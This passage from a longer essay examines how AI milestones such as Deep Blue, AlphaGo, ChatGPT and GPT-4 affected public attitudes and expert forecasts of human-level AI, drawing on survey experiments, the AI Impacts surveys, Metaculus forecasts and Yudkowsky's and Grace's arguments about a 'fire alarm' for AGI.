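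But if ScienceBlog describes the question correctly, the worry was about job loss within the next decade, which from March 2024 means before 2034. A credible forecast for 2060 is no reason to fear losing a job before 2034, and if anything should be reassuring. The teacher might still worry more because the text made her think about automation, without working out what the date implied. In that case, any of the three years might have had the same effect. The increase could also be chance, since it is one result among many.

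Menon and Zhang didn't test whether respondents found the forecasts credible, so their explanation remains a guess. Future experiments could ask respondents how believable they found the date, or attribute the same date to different people. If the 2026 text had more effect on people who trusted its source, credibility would be a much stronger explanation.

Other experiments on dates have had mixed results. GovAI's *Trend across time* asked Americans whether they agreed that automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminate, and randomly assigned them a time frame of 10, 20 or 50 years, or none. Agreement seemed to rise only slightly with the time frame, and about a quarter of each group answered "don't know". In a 2023 study, however, Choi found that people perceived more risk from AI, but no more benefit, when its effects were presented as near. So nearness can increase perceived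 risk in some settings, even if it did little in Menon and Zhang's survey.

The finding on policy has more support. The Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019) summarises three earlier experiments by Zhang on automation. Raising people's awareness of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies that would prepare workers for it, or reduce their opposition to globalisation. Zhang published this work in 2022, before ChatGPT's launch made the subject familiar. A similar result in 2024 suggests that the weak link between hearing about automation and wanting government action is not limited to one survey.

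These experiments are quite different from a public declaration that AGI has arrived. Menon and Zhang's respondents read one text once and answered questions straight afterwards. The forecast came from "experts" in general, so respondents couldn't judge it by the speaker's record or knowledge. The text mentioned well-known models but didn't give people a new system to watch or try. A real announcement may come from a famous executive, stay in the news for weeks and arrive with a product that people can test at work.

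Those differences could make a real declaration more persuasive or less. Everyone in the date groups saw the forecast, whereas many people ignore technology news. They also saw no competing prediction, while a declaration of AGI usually draws prominent critics within hours. A famous speaker may also have an obvious commercial motive. The survey can't show which of these influences is stronger, but it does show that a date alone, from unnamed experts, did little to change Americans' views in early 2024.

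### Changing the tone instead of the date

Most experiments on media messages about AI vary whether the message is hopeful or frightening. For *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues surveyed 1,936 US adults in March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI. Some also read a "social progress" sentence saying AI could make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Others read a "Pandora's box" sentence about dangers, disrupted lives and the possible end of humanity. A third group read both sentences in random order, and a control group read neither.

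Respondents then said how much they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. The researchers reversed the answers on the ban and averaged all three into a score from 0 to 4. The average score was 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence, 2.41 among those who read the frightening one, 2.55 among those who read both and 2.50 in the control group, which read neither. The hopeful and frightening groups differed significantly, but only by about a sixth of a standard deviation. Neither differed significantly from the control group.

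Bingaman and colleagues also varied the pictures. Each person saw Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, friendly robots, the murderous machines of the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films, or no picture. The pictures had no significant effect by themselves, but they changed the effect of the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, when the hopeful sentence came with the voice assistants, and lowest, at 2.22, when the frightening sentence came with the film villains. That difference of about half a point probably overstates the true effect, because it compares the highest and lowest of 16 fairly small groups.

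The researchers point out that one sentence is a weak treatment. A later experiment, which surveyed 3,165 Americans in May 2024, used mock news articles of just over 400 words. One article said AI would bring better health care, more efficient work, safer streets and personalised teaching, and the other covered the same topics negatively. The articles influenced people's beliefs about AI's effects and their support for developing it. A full article may work better than a sentence because it gives people reasons, but that also makes it harder to attribute the result to tone alone. For example, someone who learns that AI could help doctors diagnose disease has received new information as well as a positive description.

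The two experiments asked respondents whether AI would be good or bad and whether they wanted more of it, but not when it would reach any level of ability. People's views of AI can change without changing when they expect AGI. For example, someone who reads that AI could end humanity may turn against it while still expecting AGI in 2050. Evidence that media coverage changes support for AI therefore doesn't show that it changes expectations about when AGI will arrive.

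The same gap appears in research on the politics of AI. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy on why AI has not become a strongly polarising political issue, examining factual knowledge about AI and automation and beliefs about its economic effects. These beliefs are closer to Menon and Zhang's subject than general approval of AI is, but believing that AI will destroy jobs is different from estimating when human-level AI will arrive.

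Using a system might affect people more than reading about one. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, tested this in an online experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in Britain. Direct exposure to generative AI did not make people feel that their jobs were at greater risk, and it gave them a more favourable view of the technology, but it also made them more supportive of progressive social policy. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, the texts raised concern about unemployment without changing policy preferences, so worry about jobs and support for government help evidently don't have to change together.

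This British experiment comes closer to what happens after a real product launch, when millions of people try a new model. But Haslberger and colleagues measured perceived risk and political attitudes, and people could change their AGI timelines without changing either. An accountant impressed by a chatbot might expect AGI ten years sooner and still feel safe in her job, because she expects to use the chatbot herself.

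## Chess in 1997 and Go in 2016

On 11 May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in the last game of a six-game match, finishing with two wins, one loss and three draws. Kasparov had never lost a match before, and the news made front pages everywhere, according to the Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997). In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Many people had treated each game as a test of real intelligence, so either victory could reasonably have led them to expect AGI sooner. Expert surveys from 2016 and 2019 provide a partial check for Go, and they show little sign that AlphaGo's victory had this effect.

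### What chess was supposed to prove

In 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Meanwhile, some writers came to think that playing chess at that level would require general intelligence. Douglas Hofstadter speculated in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that a program able to beat anyone at chess could do more than play chess, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. If he was right, a computer champion would be strong evidence that AGI was close or already here.

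Like other chess programs of the time, Deep Blue relied on search, which The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) explained two months after the match. A chess player has about 35 legal moves on an average turn. The program examines each of them, then each possible reply, then each reply to that. Four moves ahead there are 35 × 35 × 35 × 35 possibilities, or about 1.5 million. Fourteen moves ahead there are more than a billion trillion.

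No computer could examine them all, so programmers use pruning. Once the program finds that a move allows a crushing reply, it stops studying that move. Pruning reduces a 14-move search to 50 or 60 billion possibilities. Deep Blue analysed about 200 million positions a second, so it could examine that many in four or five minutes.

The program also scores the position at the end of each line, using a formula called an evaluation function. A pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, and the formula adjusts these values for where each piece stands and how safe the king is. The program then works backwards from the scores, assuming that both sides always choose their best move, and plays the move with the best result. Deep Blue's developers chose the features in its formula and tuned them largely by hand, so almost nothing in it could be reused for a task other than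 chess.

IBM's chief executive, Louis Gerstner, described the contest as "the world's best chess player vs. Garry Kasparov". He had a commercial interest in promoting IBM's computers, but his claim was only about chess. Commentators gave the match a wider meaning. The *Be Afraid* column, published two weeks after the match, argued that its real significance was not the stunning result. Science News (1997) quoted the organiser of a games event, who pointed out that ten years earlier computers had been nowhere near championship level in any of the games, and that they now had the edge in several. A decade after the match, Hoekenga wrote in *Mind over Machine* that its historical significance had been hard to assess at the time.

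### When it is right to discount a success

Many critics soon argued that IBM's team had tailored its methods to one narrow problem, and that Go would be a better test. People in AI often complain that this response is another case of the AI effect, in which a task stops counting as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. If critics respond this way every time, no achievement can persuade them that AGI is getting closer.

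The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AGI to be extremely dangerous and does not want to play down progress towards it, thinks the critics are sometimes right. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he argues that the first impressive tasks machines master are a biased sample. Nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task requires or how easily a machine could do it by some shortcut. If ten tasks look equally hard but one has an easy shortcut, machines will probably master that one first. Their early success then mostly shows that people had overestimated the task's difficulty.

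An example with invented numbers shows how this should affect a timeline. In 1996 a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AGI is near, meaning that it will arrive within 30 years. She thinks it equally likely that championship chess requires general intelligence and that fast search is enough. In 100 worlds that match her beliefs, each view of chess is true in 50, and AGI is near in 10 of each 50. If chess requires general intelligence, she expects a computer to win in 1997 in only 5 worlds, all of them among the 10 where AGI is near. If search is enough, the result depends on hardware speed and has nothing to do with AGI, so she expects a win in half of those 50 worlds, 5 where AGI is near and 20 where it is not.

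When she hears that Deep Blue has won, 30 worlds are still possible, and AGI is near in 10 of them, so her estimate rises from 20% to 33%. Then she reads how the machine works, which rules out the 5 worlds in which chess required general intelligence. AGI is near in 5 of the remaining 25, so her estimate returns to 20%. Both changes follow from the evidence, though a colleague might accuse her of moving the goalposts.

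She discounts the win because of the method behind it. Someone who discounts it only because a machine did it has learned nothing, and will make the same excuse when the method is much more general. Yudkowsky thinks people learned from Deep Blue mainly that a machine can win at chess without techniques that generalise easily, whereas they learned from AlphaGo mainly that existing AI techniques would go further towards generality than expected.

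### AlphaGo and the hundred-year forecast

The best-known forecast about Go comes from the 1997 New York Times report, which quoted Piet Hut as saying, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". He added that it might take even longer. Hut was an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a fan of the game, not an AI researcher. Retellings have obscured who made the forecast. For example, an account in Wei's *Notch one more for computers* attributes the sentence to the article rather than to Hut.

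People who wrote Go programs were pessimistic too. The Ing foundation in Taipei had offered $1.4 million for a program that could beat a human champion, and the offer was due to expire in 2000. The New York Times reported that programmers hoped the foundation would extend it by another century or two.

They had good reasons. In Go, two players take turns placing identical stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround territory and capture the other's stones. A player has about 200 possible moves on an average turn, so four moves lead to 1.6 billion possibilities, compared with 1.5 million in chess. Even with pruning, a computer as fast as Deep Blue would have needed a year and a half to look 14 moves ahead.

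Evaluation was an even bigger problem. A chess program can count pieces, but the territory a Go player currently holds is a poor guide to who is winning, because a single stone can doom a group that looked secure. Expert players learn over years to recognise such groups at a glance. David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest programs of the time, tried to supply this knowledge by hand. His program contained about 1,100 patterns and about 200 strategic ideas, such as attacking a weak group. He called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go" and said that a program would have to play "smart like a person".

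The newspaper itself went much further, writing that if a computer ever defeated a human Go champion, it would be a sign that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". Anyone who remembered that sentence in 2016 had a reason to expect AGI sooner.

Not everyone agreed that Go would be so revealing. ChessBase's *Forget chess*, a reply to a 2002 newspaper article that made a similar case for the game, said that work on Go might lead to breakthroughs in imitating human intuition, but that someone was far more likely to find a number-crunching solution first, as had happened with chess.

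Go programs improved greatly before AlphaGo. Scientific American's *Silicon Smackdown*, published about a decade after Deep Blue's victory, described a new algorithm that could challenge strong human players. In March 2013 the program Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida, a professional and five-time Japanese champion, with a four-stone advantage. It later lost a series of games without a handicap to the German amateur Franz-Jozef Dickhut. According to the encyclopedia article *Computer Go*, no stronger player had agreed to a serious contest with a program on even terms.

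In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, guessed that machines might need another ten years to beat top professionals without a handicap. Coulom knew the programs as well as anyone, and his guess was much closer than Hut's but still several times too long. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none in October 2015. Five months later it beat Lee four games to one, in the first match without a handicap between a computer and a professional of the highest rank. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player.

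AlphaGo also searched through possible moves, but it had learned which ones to consider. Its developers trained a neural network, a program that adjusts millions of internal numbers to fit examples, on the games of strong human players until it could suggest promising moves in any position. They improved it by having it play against earlier versions of itself. A second network learned from these self-play games to estimate which player would win from a given position, so nobody had to write rules for recognizing, for example, a group of stones that could not be saved. During a match, the first network narrowed the search to a few plausible moves, and the second, together with quick simulated games, judged the positions they led to. In October 2017, DeepMind presented a version that learned entirely by playing against itself.

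Fotland was right that brute force alone would fail, and ChessBase was right that a program could win at Go without thinking much like a person. The 1997 forecasts were wrong because the forecasters assumed that programmers would keep coding Go knowledge by hand. Yudkowsky considers this a common mistake. Based on an informal question on Twitter, he suggests that a single graduate student can do in a week what the whole field of machine learning could barely do five years earlier. If so, the difficulty of a task with today's tools is a poor guide to when someone will manage it.

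The AI effect reappeared within months, in a more precise form. The 2016 AI Impacts survey asked researchers when a program would beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played. AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself and Lee about 50,000, according to the survey. The median answer from 42 respondents was 17.6 years, or about 2034. A sceptic could fairly call this moving the goalposts, but the question is also reasonable, because AlphaGo needed about 2,000 times as much practice as Lee, and many jobs offer no way to practise a hundred million times.

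The matches also had political consequences in East Asia. South Korea's government announced a large AI funding programme within days of Lee's defeat in Seoul. In July 2017, two months after Ke's defeat, China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan would have taken longer than two months to prepare, so the match can't have been its only cause. Neither decision required a view about AGI. A government that expects AGI in 2080 may still spend heavily because it doesn't want its companies to fall behind.

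### Researchers' dates after AlphaGo

The first AI Impacts survey ran from 3 May to 28 June 2016, beginning less than two months after Lee's defeat. Grace and colleagues report that 67% of the researchers said machine learning had progressed faster in the second half of their careers, while only 10% said the first half. As a group, they still put HLMI 45 years away.

This date was no earlier than those in previous surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found 19 surveys on human-level AI going back to 1972. Most of the combined forecasts fell between 2035 and 2050, but those made since 2016 were later, mostly between 2040 and 2070. At face value, experts became more sceptical around the time that machines mastered Go.

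A stricter definition probably explains much of the shift. An influential earlier survey had asked about a machine that could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". HLMI covers every task, and Grace and colleagues note that the earlier survey's less demanding definition should produce earlier dates. The earlier surveys had also questioned different groups of people. The closest question to the 2016 one comes from a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, in which the median date was 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for robotics experts. But that survey also took place after AlphaGo's victory. Researchers would have needed answers to the same question from before March 2016 to measure the effect of the match.

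The surveys are more useful for the next three years, when AlphaGo beat Ke and other systems reached the top level at poker and came close in the video game StarCraft. In late 2019 and early 2020, Zhang and colleagues surveyed a new sample of machine-learning researchers. They also wrote to all 352 people who had answered in 2016, and 84 replied. The team could match the HLMI forecasts of 49 of them, and the milestone forecasts of 41, with their earlier answers. It analysed both years' data with a new method, so some of the dates it reports for the 2016 forecasts differ from those Grace and colleagues published.

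| Date for a 50% chance | Who answered | 2016 survey | 2019 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Different people each year | 2058 | 2060 |
| HLMI | The same 49 people | 2062 | 2076 |
| AI writes a *New York Times* bestseller | Different people each year | 2059 | 2034 |
| AI beats professional testers at all Atari games | Different people each year | Late 2033 | 2024 |
| AI beats the best players of *Angry Birds* | Different people each year | Mid-2020 | Late 2022 |

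Respondents in the new sample gave almost the same date for human-level AI as those in 2016, although the definition was easier to meet. The 2019 definition required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them, whereas the 2016 definition required every task. If opinion had stayed the same, the easier definition should have produced an earlier date, so the results give no reason to think that three years of milestones shortened researchers' timelines.

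The 49 people whom Zhang and colleagues re-interviewed moved their combined date 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076. This change was not statistically significant, and a group this small could easily produce it by chance. Separate tests of the two question forms found a difference among people who answered the fixed-years form (p = .03) but not among those who answered the fixed-probabilities form (p = .86). One result of .03 in two tests is weak evidence. Some of the shift could also come from people repeating the same number of years out of habit. Someone who said in 2016 that HLMI was 46 years away, and said so again in 2019, would move her date from 2062 to 2065.

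The forecasts for nearer milestones look very different. Between the two samples, 13 of 18 moved earlier, including writing a bestselling novel, by 25 years, and matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition, by 29. They moved earlier even though the change in the survey question should have made them later. The 2016 survey asked when a top laboratory could achieve each milestone within a year if it chose to, while the 2019 survey asked when someone would achieve it and make it public. Zhang and colleagues suggest that new language models could explain the change for novels.

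But researchers' opinions may not have moved that much. Each milestone had only about 37 forecasts on average, and the 2016 survey's date for the novel was based on 27. Grace and colleagues originally published that date as 2049, and the new method of combining answers moved it by ten years using the same data. The survey team also changed the dates on the fixed-years form from 10, 20 and 50 years ahead to 1, 5 and 10, which may have drawn people towards nearer forecasts. The dates for only three of the milestones changed significantly on one statistical test, and none did on another.

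The re-interviewed researchers provide better evidence, and their milestone forecasts did not change significantly overall. Those who answered the fixed-probabilities form gave later dates in 2019 than in 2016 (p = .041). The only evidence that researchers moved their milestone dates earlier after 2016 therefore comes from comparing different people.

Even a real change in milestone dates might not have changed forecasts of HLMI. In the new 2019 sample, Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between the two. Researchers who expected a machine-written bestseller soon were no more likely than others to expect HLMI soon. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people estimate when AGI will arrive by counting the milestones still to come, because those who expected early success with novels and theorems should then also have expected HLMI early.

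The full list of milestones is another reason for restraint, because in 2022 it gave forecasters little reason to think that progress had outrun expectations. The 2016 group's forecasts implied that about four milestones would be met by the start of that year, but only two were. *Angry Birds*, which the group had expected to be first, had not been met. Experts seem to have badly underestimated AI only if we look at the successes alone: Agent57 met the Atari benchmark in March 2020, more than 13 years before the group's date, and the poker win came about two years early. The shortfall in the total could be due to chance, and Zhang and colleagues add that some of the other milestones may already have been possible but that nobody had tested them.

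### The fire-alarm argument

AlphaGo's lack of effect on the surveys fits Yudkowsky's argument in October 2017, the year after Lee's defeat, that no event short of AGI itself would convince everyone that AGI was near. The title of his essay, "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", refers to an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with 10% for those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. In five of eight groups of three real participants, nobody reported it.

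Yudkowsky concludes that people hesitate mainly because they are afraid of looking foolish. He thinks a fire alarm works because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody has to be embarrassed about leaving. He expects nothing similar for AGI, because someone will always be able to explain away each sign, as people can with smoke under a door. After AlphaGo, for example, anyone could argue that Go was easier than people had thought.

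Yudkowsky also argues that experts' confidence that AGI is far away is poor evidence that it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. These cases don't show how often experts make this mistake, since nobody collects stories about people who said "fifty years" and were right. Yudkowsky accepts this, but argues that not knowing how to build something feels the same whether the solution is two years away or fifty.

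One reader of the essay illustrated this with a 20-sided die. Someone who rolls it until a 1 comes up should expect to need 20 rolls. If the first 50 rolls fail, she should still expect to need 20 more, even just before the roll that succeeds. If AGI depends on an unpredictable discovery, a forecaster could similarly say "about 45 years" every year until it happens and be reasoning correctly each time, even though her predicted date would move a year later each year. The die is an extreme case, though, because its past rolls give no information about the next one. AlphaGo did give some information about how far learning methods could go, so a forecaster who treated it as another failed roll would be ignoring evidence.

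At a conference where most of a panel had agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked the panelists to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively answered. One named a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, where the best systems then scored 50% or 60%. Within months a new result reached about 70%, still below the predicted limit. He infers that confident statements about distant AGI came more from a wish to sound sensible than from any model of progress.

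Grace (2021), who led the AI Impacts surveys, agrees that embarrassment makes people too slow to respond to danger. But she doubts they need an alarm to overcome it, because alarms don't reliably have that effect even in fires. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm was also ringing, but people surrounded by unconcerned actors stayed in their seats. She thinks alarms mostly work in other ways, such as waking people or giving an authority a reason to order everyone out.

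In her account, concern usually builds gradually. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another says yes, a third goes to look, and each response makes it a little easier for the next person to take the danger seriously. Her examples are the hole in the ozone layer and early genetic engineering, where a few worried scientists gradually persuaded others without any single decisive event. A striking AI system can contribute by giving people something to point to, because asking "have you seen GPT-3?" is easier than saying that AI just seems frightening.

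Grace suggests that the news of Stephen Hawking's concern about AI was arguably more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was. Hawking had no special knowledge of AI and offered no new evidence about what machines could do. But he put his reputation behind the concern, so other people could repeat it at less risk to their own. A famous person's claim that AGI has arrived could similarly lead people to voice short timelines they already held in private, and an observer could mistake this for a change of belief.

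The 2016 survey was confidential, and its dates were still distant, which suggests that researchers were not simply hiding short timelines from their colleagues. But embarrassment may also affect what people believe. Grace notes that the students who had failed to report the smoke said afterwards that they had taken it for steam, smog or even a truth gas, not a fire. Nearly all of them denied that the other people in the room had influenced them, so a confidential questionnaire would not have changed their answers.

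Yudkowsky and Grace disagree about when people will act on a danger, and people's actions and timelines can change independently. Neither writer was mainly trying to explain survey dates, but their accounts suggest different patterns. Yudkowsky expected uncertainty about AGI to stay much the same until AGI was very close, whatever milestones came first, while Grace expected the evidence and the discussion to keep evolving. The surveys from 2016 to 2019 look more like his prediction. The 13-year drop in the HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys looks more like hers, unless AGI was already very close.

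## ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2022 to 2023

In May 2022, a month before AI Impacts began its second survey, DeepMind presented Gato, a single neural network that could caption images, hold a conversation, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. Its developers trained it on 604 control tasks, such as games and simulated robotics, and it reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of them. An opinion writer at The Next Web responded that Gato made him fear humans would never achieve AGI. Nando de Freitas, a DeepMind research director who had worked on Gato, disagreed on Twitter: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!"

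De Freitas meant that researchers already had the right approach and would reach AGI by making such models bigger, safer, faster and better at remembering. He wasn't claiming that Gato was close to AGI, and he replied "Far still" when another researcher asked how far it was from passing a real Turing test.

Gato was weak evidence for his view. It had only 1.2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, compared with 175 billion in OpenAI's language model GPT-3, so it couldn't show what would happen at a much larger scale. It had learned most of its control tasks by imitating specialised programs that could already do them. DeepMind didn't release the model, so outsiders had to rely on the company's paper and videos, and on opinions such as de Freitas's.

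Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers from 12 June to 3 August 2022, while the argument was still recent. In the respondents' combined forecast, the chance of HLMI reached 50% in 2060, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. Gato may have had some effect, since a survey in April 2022, before its release, might have shown a later date. But six years of progress, including GPT-3 and Gato, had brought the date forward by only one year.

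### Two systems that anyone could try

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", and a million people signed up within five days. It ran on a language model from the GPT-3.5 series. OpenAI's trainers had written sample conversations and ranked the model's replies, and the company used the rankings to train the model to give replies that people preferred.

OpenAI did not present ChatGPT as AGI. In December 2022 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "incredibly limited" and said it was good enough at some things to create a misleading impression of greatness. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in January 2023 that its underlying techniques were not particularly innovative. He had a point, because OpenAI had been selling programmers access to closely related models for months. Specialists who had used those models had little reason to change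 their AGI timelines when ChatGPT came out.

Many AI researchers, however, may never have had a long conversation with a language model, especially if they worked on computer vision or robot control. ChatGPT let them learn in an afternoon what such a model could and couldn't do, so the release gave them real evidence even though the underlying abilities were months old.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and reported that it scored in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, whereas GPT-3.5 had scored in about the bottom 10%. Eric Martínez later estimated a considerably lower rank for GPT-4, partly because the original comparison group seemed to include many people retaking the exam after failing it. Paying subscribers could try GPT-4 on launch day, so they encountered OpenAI's claims and the system itself at almost the same time.

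### What Microsoft's researchers meant by "sparks"

Eight days after GPT-4's launch, Sébastien Bubeck and 13 colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. The paper made the best-known claim about GPT-4, concluding that the model could reasonably count as "an early (yet still incomplete) version of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) system". Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, and the researchers had been testing an early version of GPT-4 for months.

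Bubeck and colleagues didn't know whether GPT-4's training data included the answers to standard tests, so they made up many of their own. In one, they asked for a unicorn in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams with typed commands. GPT-4 produced a crude but recognisable drawing. They then deleted the commands for the horn and asked GPT-4 to put it back, which it did in the right place. In another test, they asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 suggested arranging the eggs in a three-by-three square on the book and laying the laptop on top, whereas the older ChatGPT model proposed balancing eggs on the nail.

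A more formal test used 100 programming problems that the practice site LeetCode had published after October 2022, so GPT-4 was less likely to have seen the solutions. It solved 38% on the first attempt, about the same as the site's human users. The researchers also tried it on mathematics, law, medicine and questions about what the characters in a story believe. They argued that this breadth, more than any single score, set GPT-4 apart from earlier systems.

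"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" also reported serious failures. On short arithmetic problems such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, GPT-4 was right only 58% of the time, although it did far better when told to write down each step. It also struggled to write a short poem whose last line reversed the word order of the first and still made sense. A person would choose a first line that works backwards, but GPT-4 wrote an ordinary one, so its last line was nonsense. The researchers suspected that it planned badly because it produced text one word at a time and couldn't go back.

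These failures made the choice of definition important. Bubeck and colleagues started from a 1994 statement by 52 psychologists, which described intelligence as including the ability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, understand complex ideas and learn from experience. They reported that GPT-4 was poor at planning and could not keep learning from experience after training. They therefore called it "incomplete", but they set no threshold for how many abilities a system could lack and still count as an early AGI, so a critic could accept all their results and still reject the paper's title.

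Other researchers objected that they could not reproduce the experiments. OpenAI had continued to train GPT-4 before releasing it, so the public version differed from the one Microsoft had tested, and Bubeck said in a talk that later safety training had made its unicorn drawings worse. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that without access to the model or its training data, outsiders could not tell whether it was reasoning or recalling similar examples. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told The New York Times that big companies were using the format of a research paper for public relations. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" had described its own approach as "somewhat subjective and informal".

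The objection applies most strongly to the exact results. Anyone with a subscription could give the public GPT-4 similar puzzles, and it was clearly better at many of them than the first ChatGPT. But users could not test whether "AGI" was the right word for it. Someone who adopted Microsoft's use of the term might have moved their date for AGI to 2023 without expecting machines to replace human workers any sooner.

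### The surveys on either side

AI Impacts avoided this problem by keeping its definition of HLMI the same. Grace and colleagues ran their third survey from 5 to 24 October 2023, seven months after GPT-4's launch. The table also includes the December 2024 survey.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI, 50% chance | Full automation of labour, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
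| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

Between the first two of these surveys, the HLMI date moved 13 years closer and the full-automation date 48 years closer, but the two waiting times fell by almost the same proportion. The wait for HLMI dropped from 37 years to 24, and the wait for full automation from about 142 years to 93, a fall of roughly a third in each case.

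The change between 2022 and 2023 is unlikely to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues found it significant for both HLMI (p = .0001) and full automation (p = .0052) among people who answered the fixed-probabilities form. The form of the question can't explain the change either, because even the people who answered the fixed-years form in 2023, which produces later dates, put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both forms combined in 2022.

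Greater optimism about AI among researchers from the four publication venues added in 2023 probably doesn't explain why the HLMI forecast moved from 2060 to 2047. That year, 58% of respondents had published in one of the two original venues, NeurIPS and ICML. If they had still expected HLMI in 2060, the other 42% would have had to expect it around 2029 for a simple average to fall to 2047. (The survey averages probability curves, so this is only a rough guide.) A 30-year gap between the groups would have been hard to miss, and Grace and colleagues found no notable difference.

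Other differences between the samples are harder to rule out. In 2022, 73% of the people who started the survey finished it, compared with 95% in 2023. The researchers looked for signs that participation had distorted the results and found none large enough to matter much. They did not survey the same people twice, though, so the figures can't show how many people changed their minds.

Forecasts for narrower tasks moved less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, forecasts moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. This slightly understates the change in opinion. More than a year passed between the surveys, so giving a date one year earlier meant shortening the expected wait by more than two years.

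The comparison with 2016 is less striking. Of the 18 tasks from the 2016 survey that researchers could compare, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys. The full-automation date had moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, so more than half of its 48-year move earlier reversed that change. The HLMI date did not move later between 2016 and 2022, so its 13-year move earlier is better evidence of a new change in opinion.

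### The survey of December 2024

The fourth survey's report, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, when its data were more than 18 months old. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, gives dates of 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation, and lists the 2022 HLMI date as 2059 rather than 2060. Grace and colleagues explain in their preprint that they originally reported 2059, and that small changes to their code and data cleaning later moved the date by a year.

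AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. According to Portfolio, it then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. The survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because they have been publishing less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents. If researchers at those companies expect HLMI sooner than academics do, the survey's date is later than the one the whole field would give.

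The HLMI date moved five years closer in the 14 months after October 2023, compared with 13 years in the roughly 15 months before. Researchers kept shortening their timelines after the first excitement about ChatGPT, but more slowly. None of the 2023 drop had reversed by the end of 2024, which suggests it was more than a passing reaction to publicity.

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also dates o3's striking results on tests of abstract reasoning and mathematics to that month. Portfolio dates the survey only to December, so some respondents may have answered after the announcement. Anyone who answered before 20 December could not have known about it, so it would be a mistake to treat 2042 as the profession's response to o3.

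### Metaculus moved first

Forecasters on Metaculus reacted earlier than the surveyed researchers. Their median forecast for weakly general AI fell from around 2040 at the start of 2022 to the late 2020s by the end of May. Most of the fall came in April and May, when Google presented PaLM, a language model that could explain jokes; OpenAI presented the image generator DALL-E 2; and DeepMind presented Gato. ChatGPT's release six months later had much less effect. After GPT-4's release, the median moved to about 2026.

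The median forecast for the harder question, on the first general AI system, changed more slowly. It was still around 2040 when ChatGPT came out. Grace and colleagues cite a median of 2039 from a review of forecasts published in early 2023, before GPT-4, and say it had dropped to 2031 by 2025. Much of that drop had happened by summer 2023, when the median was in the early 2030s.

Part of the difference comes from what each question required. PaLM did well on Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles in the easier question, but it gave forecasters less reason to expect a robot that could assemble a model car, which the harder question required. A forecaster could therefore have moved her date for weakly general AI by a decade while changing her date for human-level AI much less.

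Some specialists had also shortened their timelines before ChatGPT. In August 2022 Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. People who followed language models closely had already seen many of the capabilities that others first saw in ChatGPT. The surveyed researchers, most of whom had not thought extensively about timelines, may have been catching up in 2023, which would explain why their forecasts changed suddenly after barely moving for six years.

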